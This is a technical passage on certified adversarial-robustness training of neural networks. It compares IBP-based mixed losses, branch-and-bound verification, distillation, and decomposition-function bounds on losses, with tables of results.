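| α or λ | SABR | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
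| 0 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| 0.1 | 0.517 | 0.517 | 0.519 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.590 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

With the parameter at 0.1, every loss is below 0.560, so none is a sound bound. At 0.5, every loss exceeds 0.560, but only because the parameter is large enough for this input.

The losses differ more when the interval bound is very loose. For example, with two classes, an attacked loss of 0.5, a bound of 50 and α = 0.01, the loss is 0.995 for MTL-IBP, 0.730 for CC-IBP and 0.524 for Exp-IBP. This is why Exp-IBP needs a larger α. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues found the best trade-off near α = 0.1 for Exp-IBP, near 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. At 8/255 the best value was around 0.5 for all three, because stronger verifiers are less effective against large perturbations and the network has to be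 easier to certify.

Choosing α to bring the training loss as close as possible to the true adversarial loss does not reliably produce the best network. De Palma and colleagues tested this on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using the result of a long verifier run in place of the true loss, which they could not compute. The best networks came from training losses that were above the verifier's value at 2/255 and below it at 8/255.

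Mao and colleagues measured how much tightness these methods lose. All networks in the table have the same four-layer architecture and were tested on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives tightness, then clean and certified accuracy in per cent. IBP-R trains mainly on attacks and uses IBP only for a weak penalty.

| Method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 / 81.2 / – | 0.007 / 69.3 / – |
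| IBP-R | 0.033 / 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 / 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 / 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 / 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 / 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 / 42.2 / 31.0 |

Of the three certifiable networks, the one with a tightness of only 0.033 has the highest certified accuracy at the small perturbation and the lowest at the large one.

Mixed losses have uses beyond certificates. In their 2024 paper on empirical robustness, De Palma and colleagues used Exp-IBP to prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks resists those attacks but loses almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, they also found settings in which plain IBP training gave more robustness to actual attacks than ten-step PGD training did.

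### Certification after training

The training loss no longer guarantees anything, so the certificate has to come from a separate verifier, usually branch and bound. This method computes bounds on the score differences. If the bounds are inconclusive, it picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into one case where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It bounds each case separately and keeps splitting until every case is proved, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

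The example network needs only one split. If x1 is at least x2, then z2 − z1 = x1 − 3x2, which is at most −0.6. Otherwise h2 = 0 and z2 − z1 = −(x1 + x2), which is at most −0.8. The true maximum is the larger of these, −0.6, whereas IBP with the merged last layer gave a bound of −0.4. In a large network the number of cases can double with every split, so training still has to keep most ReLUs decided and the initial bounds reasonably tight. Networks trained only on attacks usually don't meet these conditions, so verifiers cannot certify them in a reasonable time.

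De Palma and colleagues used branch and bound to compare the expressive losses with earlier methods. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, as percentages. The IBP and SABR figures are the best they found in the literature.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 68.06 / 56.18 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.40 / 19.92 | 15.96 / 6.13 |
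| SABR | 79.89 / 63.28 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.97 / 21.36 | – |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 | 38.61 / 26.39 | 19.62 / 11.87 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 20.15 / 12.13 |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 | 38.71 / 26.18 | 22.73 / 13.30 |

At 2/255, clean accuracy is about 12 points higher than with IBP training, and certified accuracy is up to 8 points higher. At 8/255, certified accuracy is almost the same. SortNet, an architecture designed to be robust, did better at 8/255, with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy.

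Part of the advantage over SABR comes from tuning. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR themselves on the two larger datasets, it came close to the other expressive losses. They also chose settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation, a common practice that makes all such figures somewhat optimistic.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Networks trained on attacks keep much more of their clean accuracy than certifiable networks do, so recent methods use them as teachers for certifiable networks. De Palma trains a teacher only on attacks, then trains a student with the same architecture on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the squared distance between the two networks' last-hidden-layer features.

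The penalty uses the same α as CC-IBP. It takes the student's features at the attacked input and moves them a fraction α of the way towards their lower and upper IBP bounds, which gives a smaller interval for each feature. It then adds up the squared distances from the teacher's features to the farther ends of these intervals. At α = 1 this is the endpoint bound for squared error over the whole feature box, and at α = 0 it is the squared error at the attacked input. Between these values it may be lower than the true maximum, so it is not a guaranteed bound.

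In the running network, the features are h1 and h2. If the teacher's features are (1, 0) and the attack ends at (0.4, 0.4), the student's attacked features are (0.8, 0). The penalty is 0.04 at α = 0, 0.05 at α = ½ and 0.08 at α = 1, while the true maximum is 0.04.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, by contrast, the distillation term is always an evaluation at a single attacked input.

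De Palma reports that distillation significantly improves the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy for several training methods. The students have much higher certified robustness than their teachers but lower clean accuracy. The teacher's robustness to attacks was essential.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

How much progress such results represent depends on how one compares methods. Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and papers have usually reported one combination each. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on the Pareto front if no other setting found is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

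Each method had the same search budget, and all its settings were tuned together, including the learning rate, the schedules, the attack strength and the size of ε in training. Running branch and bound on every candidate configuration would have taken too long, so a faster verifier guided the search and branch and bound was used only at the end.

Many published settings were poorly tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the new fronts for SABR and MTL-IBP dominate the results from the original papers. The original MTL-IBP result was 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, so the best trade-offs in 2026 are at least that good. The fronts also dominate results from CTBench, an earlier benchmark that tuned every method by grid search. Its tuning often favoured certified accuracy, which markedly reduced clean accuracy on some datasets.

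When methods are tuned equally, recent advances look much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for large perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues found that no method was best in every setting. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

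## How to tell whether a loss admits the bound

We can usually tell how to bound a new loss over the output box from its behaviour in one output at a time. It helps to ask three questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. In each output, does the loss only rise or only fall, whatever the other outputs are? Then the worst corner is known in advance, and one evaluation gives the exact bound.
2. Is the loss a sum of terms that each depend on one output and peak at an end of that output's interval? Then we can choose each end separately, with two evaluations per output.
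3. With the other outputs fixed, is the loss free of peaks between the ends of each output's interval? Then some corner is the worst, but with K outputs we may have to compare all 2ᴷ corners to find it.

If every answer is no, the highest loss may lie inside the box, and in general we must accept a sound bound that is somewhat too high.

### Why some corner is the worst

The property in question 3, coordinatewise quasi-convexity, means that when one output varies between two values and the others stay fixed, the loss never exceeds the larger of its values at the two endpoints. As an output increases, the loss may fall at first, but once it starts to rise it cannot fall again.

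For the proof, start from any point z in the box. Move z1 to whichever end of its interval gives the higher loss. By quasi-convexity this doesn't lower the loss. Do the same with z2, then with each remaining output. After K moves the point is a corner, and its loss is at least as high as at z. Every point in the box therefore has a corner that is at least as bad, so the worst corner gives the highest loss in the box. ∎

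In the corner rule, the right direction for each output is the same from every starting point. Here it can depend on the other outputs, so the moves may end at different corners and miss the worst one. For example, with the loss (z1 − 2)(z2 − 1) from the first section, moving either output alone from the corner z1 = 1.4, z2 = 0.8 to the other end of its interval lowers the loss, so the moves stop at that corner and miss the maximum at the opposite one.

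No known fast method can replace this search for every such loss. Take a graph, give each node an output between −1 and 1, and let the loss be the sum of (zᵢ − zⱼ)² over all edges. This loss is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every output is −1 or 1. There, an edge adds 4 if its two nodes have opposite signs and 0 otherwise. Maximising the loss therefore requires splitting the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard problem called max-cut.

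A loss that is convex in each output always passes question 3, but convexity is not necessary. The Brier score can't be convex in the logits, because it never exceeds 2 and a convex function with an upper limit on the whole line is constant. It is still quasi-convex in each logit. Raising the correct class's logit always lowers it. For a wrong class j, rescale the other classes' probabilities to add up to 1, and let s be the correct class's share and S the sum of the squared shares. As z_j rises, the score changes in the direction given by the sign of

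s − S + p_j(1 + S)

The shares don't depend on z_j, so this expression only rises with z_j. The score can turn from falling to rising but never back.

### The losses side by side

In the table, l and u are the lower and upper ends of an output's interval, y is the correct class and k runs over the wrong classes. E is the distance from the target to the farther end of the interval.

| Loss | Worst point | Bound over the box | Exact over the box? |
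|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, one correct class | Known corner | log(1 + Σ exp(u_k − l_y)) | Yes |
| Focal loss, 1 − p_y | Known corner | Loss at the worst-case logits | Yes |
| Multiclass hinge | Known corner | max(0, 1 + max u_k − l_y) | Yes |
| Summed hinge | Known corner | Σ max(0, 1 + u_k − l_y) | Yes |
| Zero-one error | Known corner | 1 if max u_k ≥ l_y, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Squared confidence error, class certified | Known corner | (1 − lowest confidence)² if correct, (highest confidence)² if wrong | Yes |
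| Squared error | Separate ends | Σ E² | Yes |
| Absolute, Huber, ε-insensitive | Separate ends | Σ loss at an error of E | Yes |
| Quantile loss | Separate ends | Σ larger of the losses at l and u | Yes |
| Autoencoder objective | Separate ends | Σ larger end value of each term | No, the target moves too |
| Gaussian likelihood | Some corner | Larger of ½(log v + E²/v) at the two ends of v | Yes |
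| Soft-label cross-entropy, KL divergence | Some corner | Sign check, then compare the remaining corners | Yes; the tangent bound is faster but can be loose |
| Brier score | Some corner | Worst-case logits if p_y is at least ½ throughout, otherwise compare corners | Yes; probability intervals are faster but can be loose |
| 1 − IoU | Some corner | Highest of 16 corners, or 1 if the rectangle can collapse | Yes |
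| 1 − cos(z − t) | Possibly inside | 2 if the interval contains the opposite direction, otherwise the larger end value | Yes |

Calibration error is missing because it depends on many images at once, so the output box of a single image doesn't determine it.

The Gaussian likelihood needs only two of its four corners, so an exact bound can take little compute even when outputs interact. The answers can also depend on the box. For example, cross-entropy with the smoothed label (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) fails question 1 in general but passes on the running box, because none of its derivatives changes sign there.

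### When the peak may lie inside

To find the maximum over an interval of a function of one output with known turning points, we only need to check whether a peak lies in the interval. *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (Meyer, 2021) gives this rule for functions that fall, rise and then fall again. The maximum is the peak value if the interval contains the peak, and otherwise the larger of the two endpoint values. Meyer applies the rule to the derivatives of activation functions, nearly all of which have this shape or a simpler one.

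Limits on the derivative are enough for a sound bound when the loss's turning point is unknown. The angle loss from earlier, 1 − cos(z1 + 1), has a maximum of 2 inside the interval [1.4, 2.4]. Its derivative there lies between −0.256 and 0.675, so the loss mostly rises. Meyer's formula takes the loss at the upper end, 1.967, and adds the most it could have fallen across the interval, 0.256 times the width of 1, which gives a bound of 2.222.

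Splitting the interval [1.4, 2.4] in half lowers the bound. On [1.4, 1.9] the loss only rises, so its maximum there is 1.971. On [1.9, 2.4] the formula gives 2.091, and this larger value is the new bound for the whole interval. Further splits bring the bound as close to 2 as we like, but halving the interval of each of K outputs produces 2ᴷ boxes.

The bound also depends on how we write the loss. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, compare two ways of writing 4 sin((x1 − x2)/4), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on the expression as written here gives an upper bound of 1.918, which is exact. If we first expand the sine into products of sines and cosines, the bound is 1.979.

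### Decomposition functions

The bounds in the table share a general form. A decomposition function for f takes two arguments, a and b, and satisfies three conditions:

- d(x, x) = f(x) for every x
- d(a, b) never falls when a rises
- d(a, b) never rises when b rises

A function that has a decomposition function is called mixed monotone. For any x between l and u, Tahir (2023), in *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions*, gives the enclosure

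d(l, u) ≤ f(x) ≤ d(u, l)

The upper bound follows from f(x) = d(x, x). Raising the first argument from x to u cannot decrease d, and neither can lowering the second from x to l, so f(x) ≤ d(u, l). Swapping u and l gives the lower bound, d(l, u) ≤ f(x). Two evaluations of d therefore bound f over the whole box, however many outputs there are.

The monotone split has the decomposition function d(a, b) = g(a) − h(b), where g and h are both nondecreasing. For a coordinatewise monotone loss, we can instead define d(a, b) as the loss at the point whose coordinates come from a where the loss increases with that output and from b where it decreases. Then d(u, l) is the loss at the corner given by the corner rule.

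Cross-entropy allows both constructions, and they give different bounds. For class 1 in the running network:

| Decomposition function | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| log(1 + exp(a2 − b1) + exp(a3 − b1)) | 0.833 |
| log(exp(a1) + exp(a2) + exp(a3)) − b1 | 1.391 |

The second row is a difference of two monotone functions, and it gives the same loose value as the term-by-term softmax bound because z1 appears in both functions.

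Engineers choosing transmit powers for wireless networks have the same choice of form. A user's data rate rises with that user's own power and falls with everyone else's, so it can be written either in the general form or as a difference of monotone functions. *Mixed Monotonic Programming for Fast Global Optimization* (2019) uses the general form and obtains tighter bounds than with the difference, which makes branch and bound converge faster. *A Survey of Recent Advances in Optimization Methods for Wireless Communications* (2024) reports that for maximising the total data rate, the general form always gives the better bound.

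Tahir also gives rules for combining decomposition functions. In a weighted sum, we swap a and b in every term with a negative weight. In a composition, the inner function's upper and lower bounds become the two arguments of the outer one. IBP does the same at each layer, so the resulting bound is sound but can have the same dependency problem.

### Different splits of the same function

A function has many decomposition functions, and some give much wider enclosures than others. Fingerhut and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. They write it as a difference g − h in two ways:

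| g(x) | h(x) | Enclosure | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] | 4 |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] | 2 |

The true range is [0, 1]. The wider split adds max(x − 1, 0) to both g and h in the narrower one. This term cancels in f, but it rises by 1 across the interval, and the enclosure evaluates g and h at opposite ends of the interval. Each end of the enclosure therefore moves outwards by 1.

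Even the better split gives an interval twice as wide as the range of f, and Fingerhut and colleagues prove that no difference of monotone functions can give a narrower one here. The width is always at least the total variation of f, which is the sum of all its rises and falls across the input interval. In the example, f rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its total variation is 2.

The proof starts from the width of the enclosure, which is the rise in g across the interval plus the rise in h. Between any two points, f = g − h can change by at most the rise in g plus the rise in h. Adding this up over successive points from l to u gives a total change in f of at most the width. ∎

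A split that reaches the limit always exists. Let V(x) be the total variation of f from l to x. Then

g(x) = ½(V(x) + f(x)), h(x) = ½(V(x) − f(x))

Neither function decreases, because V increases by at least as much as f changes. In the example, V(x) = x, and the formulas give the narrower split. With several inputs, the limit is the largest total change in f along any sequence of points in which no input decreases.

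### The limit for squared error

In the running example, the squared error (z1 − 2)² falls by 0.36 and then rises by 0.16 as z1 goes from 1.4 to 2.4. Its total variation is 0.52, so no difference of monotone functions gives an enclosure narrower than 0.52. Showing that the upper end is also at least 0.52 takes one more step, because an enclosure of that width could extend below zero.

The upper end is g(u) − h(l). Let t be the target, which lies between l and u. Since f = g − h and neither g nor h ever falls,

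g(u) = f(u) + h(u) ≥ f(u) + h(t)

h(l) = g(l) − f(l) ≤ g(t) − f(l)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

g(u) − h(l) ≥ f(u) + f(l) − f(t) = 0.16 + 0.36 − 0 = 0.52

So every bound of this form is at least 0.52, while the highest loss in the box is 0.36.

A general decomposition function can reach 0.36. Yang and Ozay, in *Tight decomposition functions for mixed monotonicity*, give a construction that Tahir states for one variable as follows:

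d(a, b) = the highest value of f on [b, a] if a > b, and the lowest value of f on [a, b] otherwise

This satisfies the conditions because raising a either widens the interval for the maximum or narrows the interval for the minimum, and neither change lowers d. Similarly, raising b never raises d. For squared error, the highest value is at an end of the interval, so d(2.4, 1.4) = max(0.16, 0.36) = 0.36. The endpoint bound is therefore a value of the tight decomposition function. The limit of 0.52 does not apply to it because the larger of two values is not a difference of monotone functions of a and b.

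Here are five decomposition functions for the same squared error, with the enclosures they give on [1.4, 2.4]:

| d(a, b) | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| a² − 4b + 4 | [−3.64, 4.16] |
| (a − 2)² + 1.2(a − b) | [−0.84, 1.36] |
| Tahir's cubics | [−0.287, 0.807] |
| max(a − 2, 0)² + max(2 − b, 0)² | [0, 0.52] |
| Tight construction | [0, 0.36] |

The first row is interval arithmetic on the expanded square. The next uses only the fact that the loss is never steeper than 1.2 on this interval. Tahir's method writes the derivative of a polynomial as one non-negative polynomial minus another, then integrates both. With s = z − 2, for example, the derivative of s² is

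2s = ½(1 + s)² − ½(1 − s)²

and integrating the two squares gives two cubics that never fall. They work for every z, whereas the slope of 1.2 is a valid limit only on this interval. Tahir proves that every polynomial, in any number of variables, has a polynomial decomposition function.

Almost any function has a tight decomposition function, so mixed monotonicity is little evidence that a loss is easy to bound. *On sufficient conditions for mixed monotonicity* (2018) also concludes that the property is fairly generic, and that its own constructions can give loose enclosures. Evaluating the tight function means finding the highest loss in the box, which is the original problem. The three questions identify the losses whose maximum can be found with one evaluation, two evaluations per output, or at most a search over corners.

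Abate, Dutreix and Coogan (2020), in *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances*, note that Yang and Ozay's construction gives the smallest box around a system's state after one time step, but not after many. IBP loses tightness from layer to layer in the same way. For continuous-time systems, Abate and colleagues prove that a best decomposition function exists under mild conditions. Evaluating it requires solving an optimisation problem at each point, although they find closed formulas in some examples.

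### Networks built from two monotone parts

Decomposition functions can bound a network as well as a loss. In the running network, the two cases for z1 from the first section combine into a single formula:

z1 = min(x1 + 3x2, 2x1 + 2x2)

This form never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it once with every input at its minimum and once with every input at its maximum gives the exact range of z1. The endpoint bound on the squared error then equals the true adversarial loss.

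Finding such a form for a large trained network is hard. Meyer instead bounds the derivatives of every run of consecutive layers (L(L + 1)/2 runs for L layers) and takes the intersection of the resulting intervals. Fingerhut and colleagues avoid the search by using the two-part networks described earlier. They keep each part monotone by using non-decreasing activation functions and the absolute values of its weights. When they instead kept the weights non-negative by periodically setting negative ones to zero, about a third of the weights ended up at exactly zero and R² dropped from 0.98 to 0.76.

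The table compares R² for ordinary and two-part networks of different depths on the function sin x + 0.3 sin 3x + 0.05x, trained without a penalty on interval width. The remaining columns give the width of each method's interval for the two-part networks, divided by the width found by sampling, for inputs that may vary by 0.05 either way. "Two passes" is the enclosure from the decomposition function, and α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimises its linear bounds for each query.

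| Layers | R², ordinary | R², two-part | Two passes | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 3.58 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 2.00 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.004 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.05 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The restriction reduces accuracy by at most about 0.01. Two passes give very loose intervals for shallow networks, though the width penalty described earlier largely fixes this. For networks with six or more layers, two passes give tighter intervals than zonotopes and CROWN. At eight layers, α-CROWN's intervals are still about 5% tighter, but they take 20,600 times as long to compute.

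On a simulated pendulum, R² was 0.988 for three-layer two-part networks and 0.994 for ordinary ones. With 20 inputs that could each vary by 0.5, two-part networks trained with the penalty had a ratio of 1.07, compared with 1.77 for zonotopes on ordinary networks. The paper also gives ratios of 1.17 and 360 for 100 inputs, but that comparison is doubtful because at least one of the ordinary networks had an R² below 0.9, and the appendix excludes such cases from comparisons between methods.

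Ratios close to 1 are possible because a function with few turning points is monotone on most short intervals, where its total variation equals the width of its range. Over the whole domain from −3 to 3, the test function has six turning points, a total variation of about 4.05 and a range about 2.07 wide, so even the best difference of monotone functions would give an interval almost twice as wide as necessary. As future work, Fingerhut and colleagues suggest more general decomposition functions, to which this limit does not apply.
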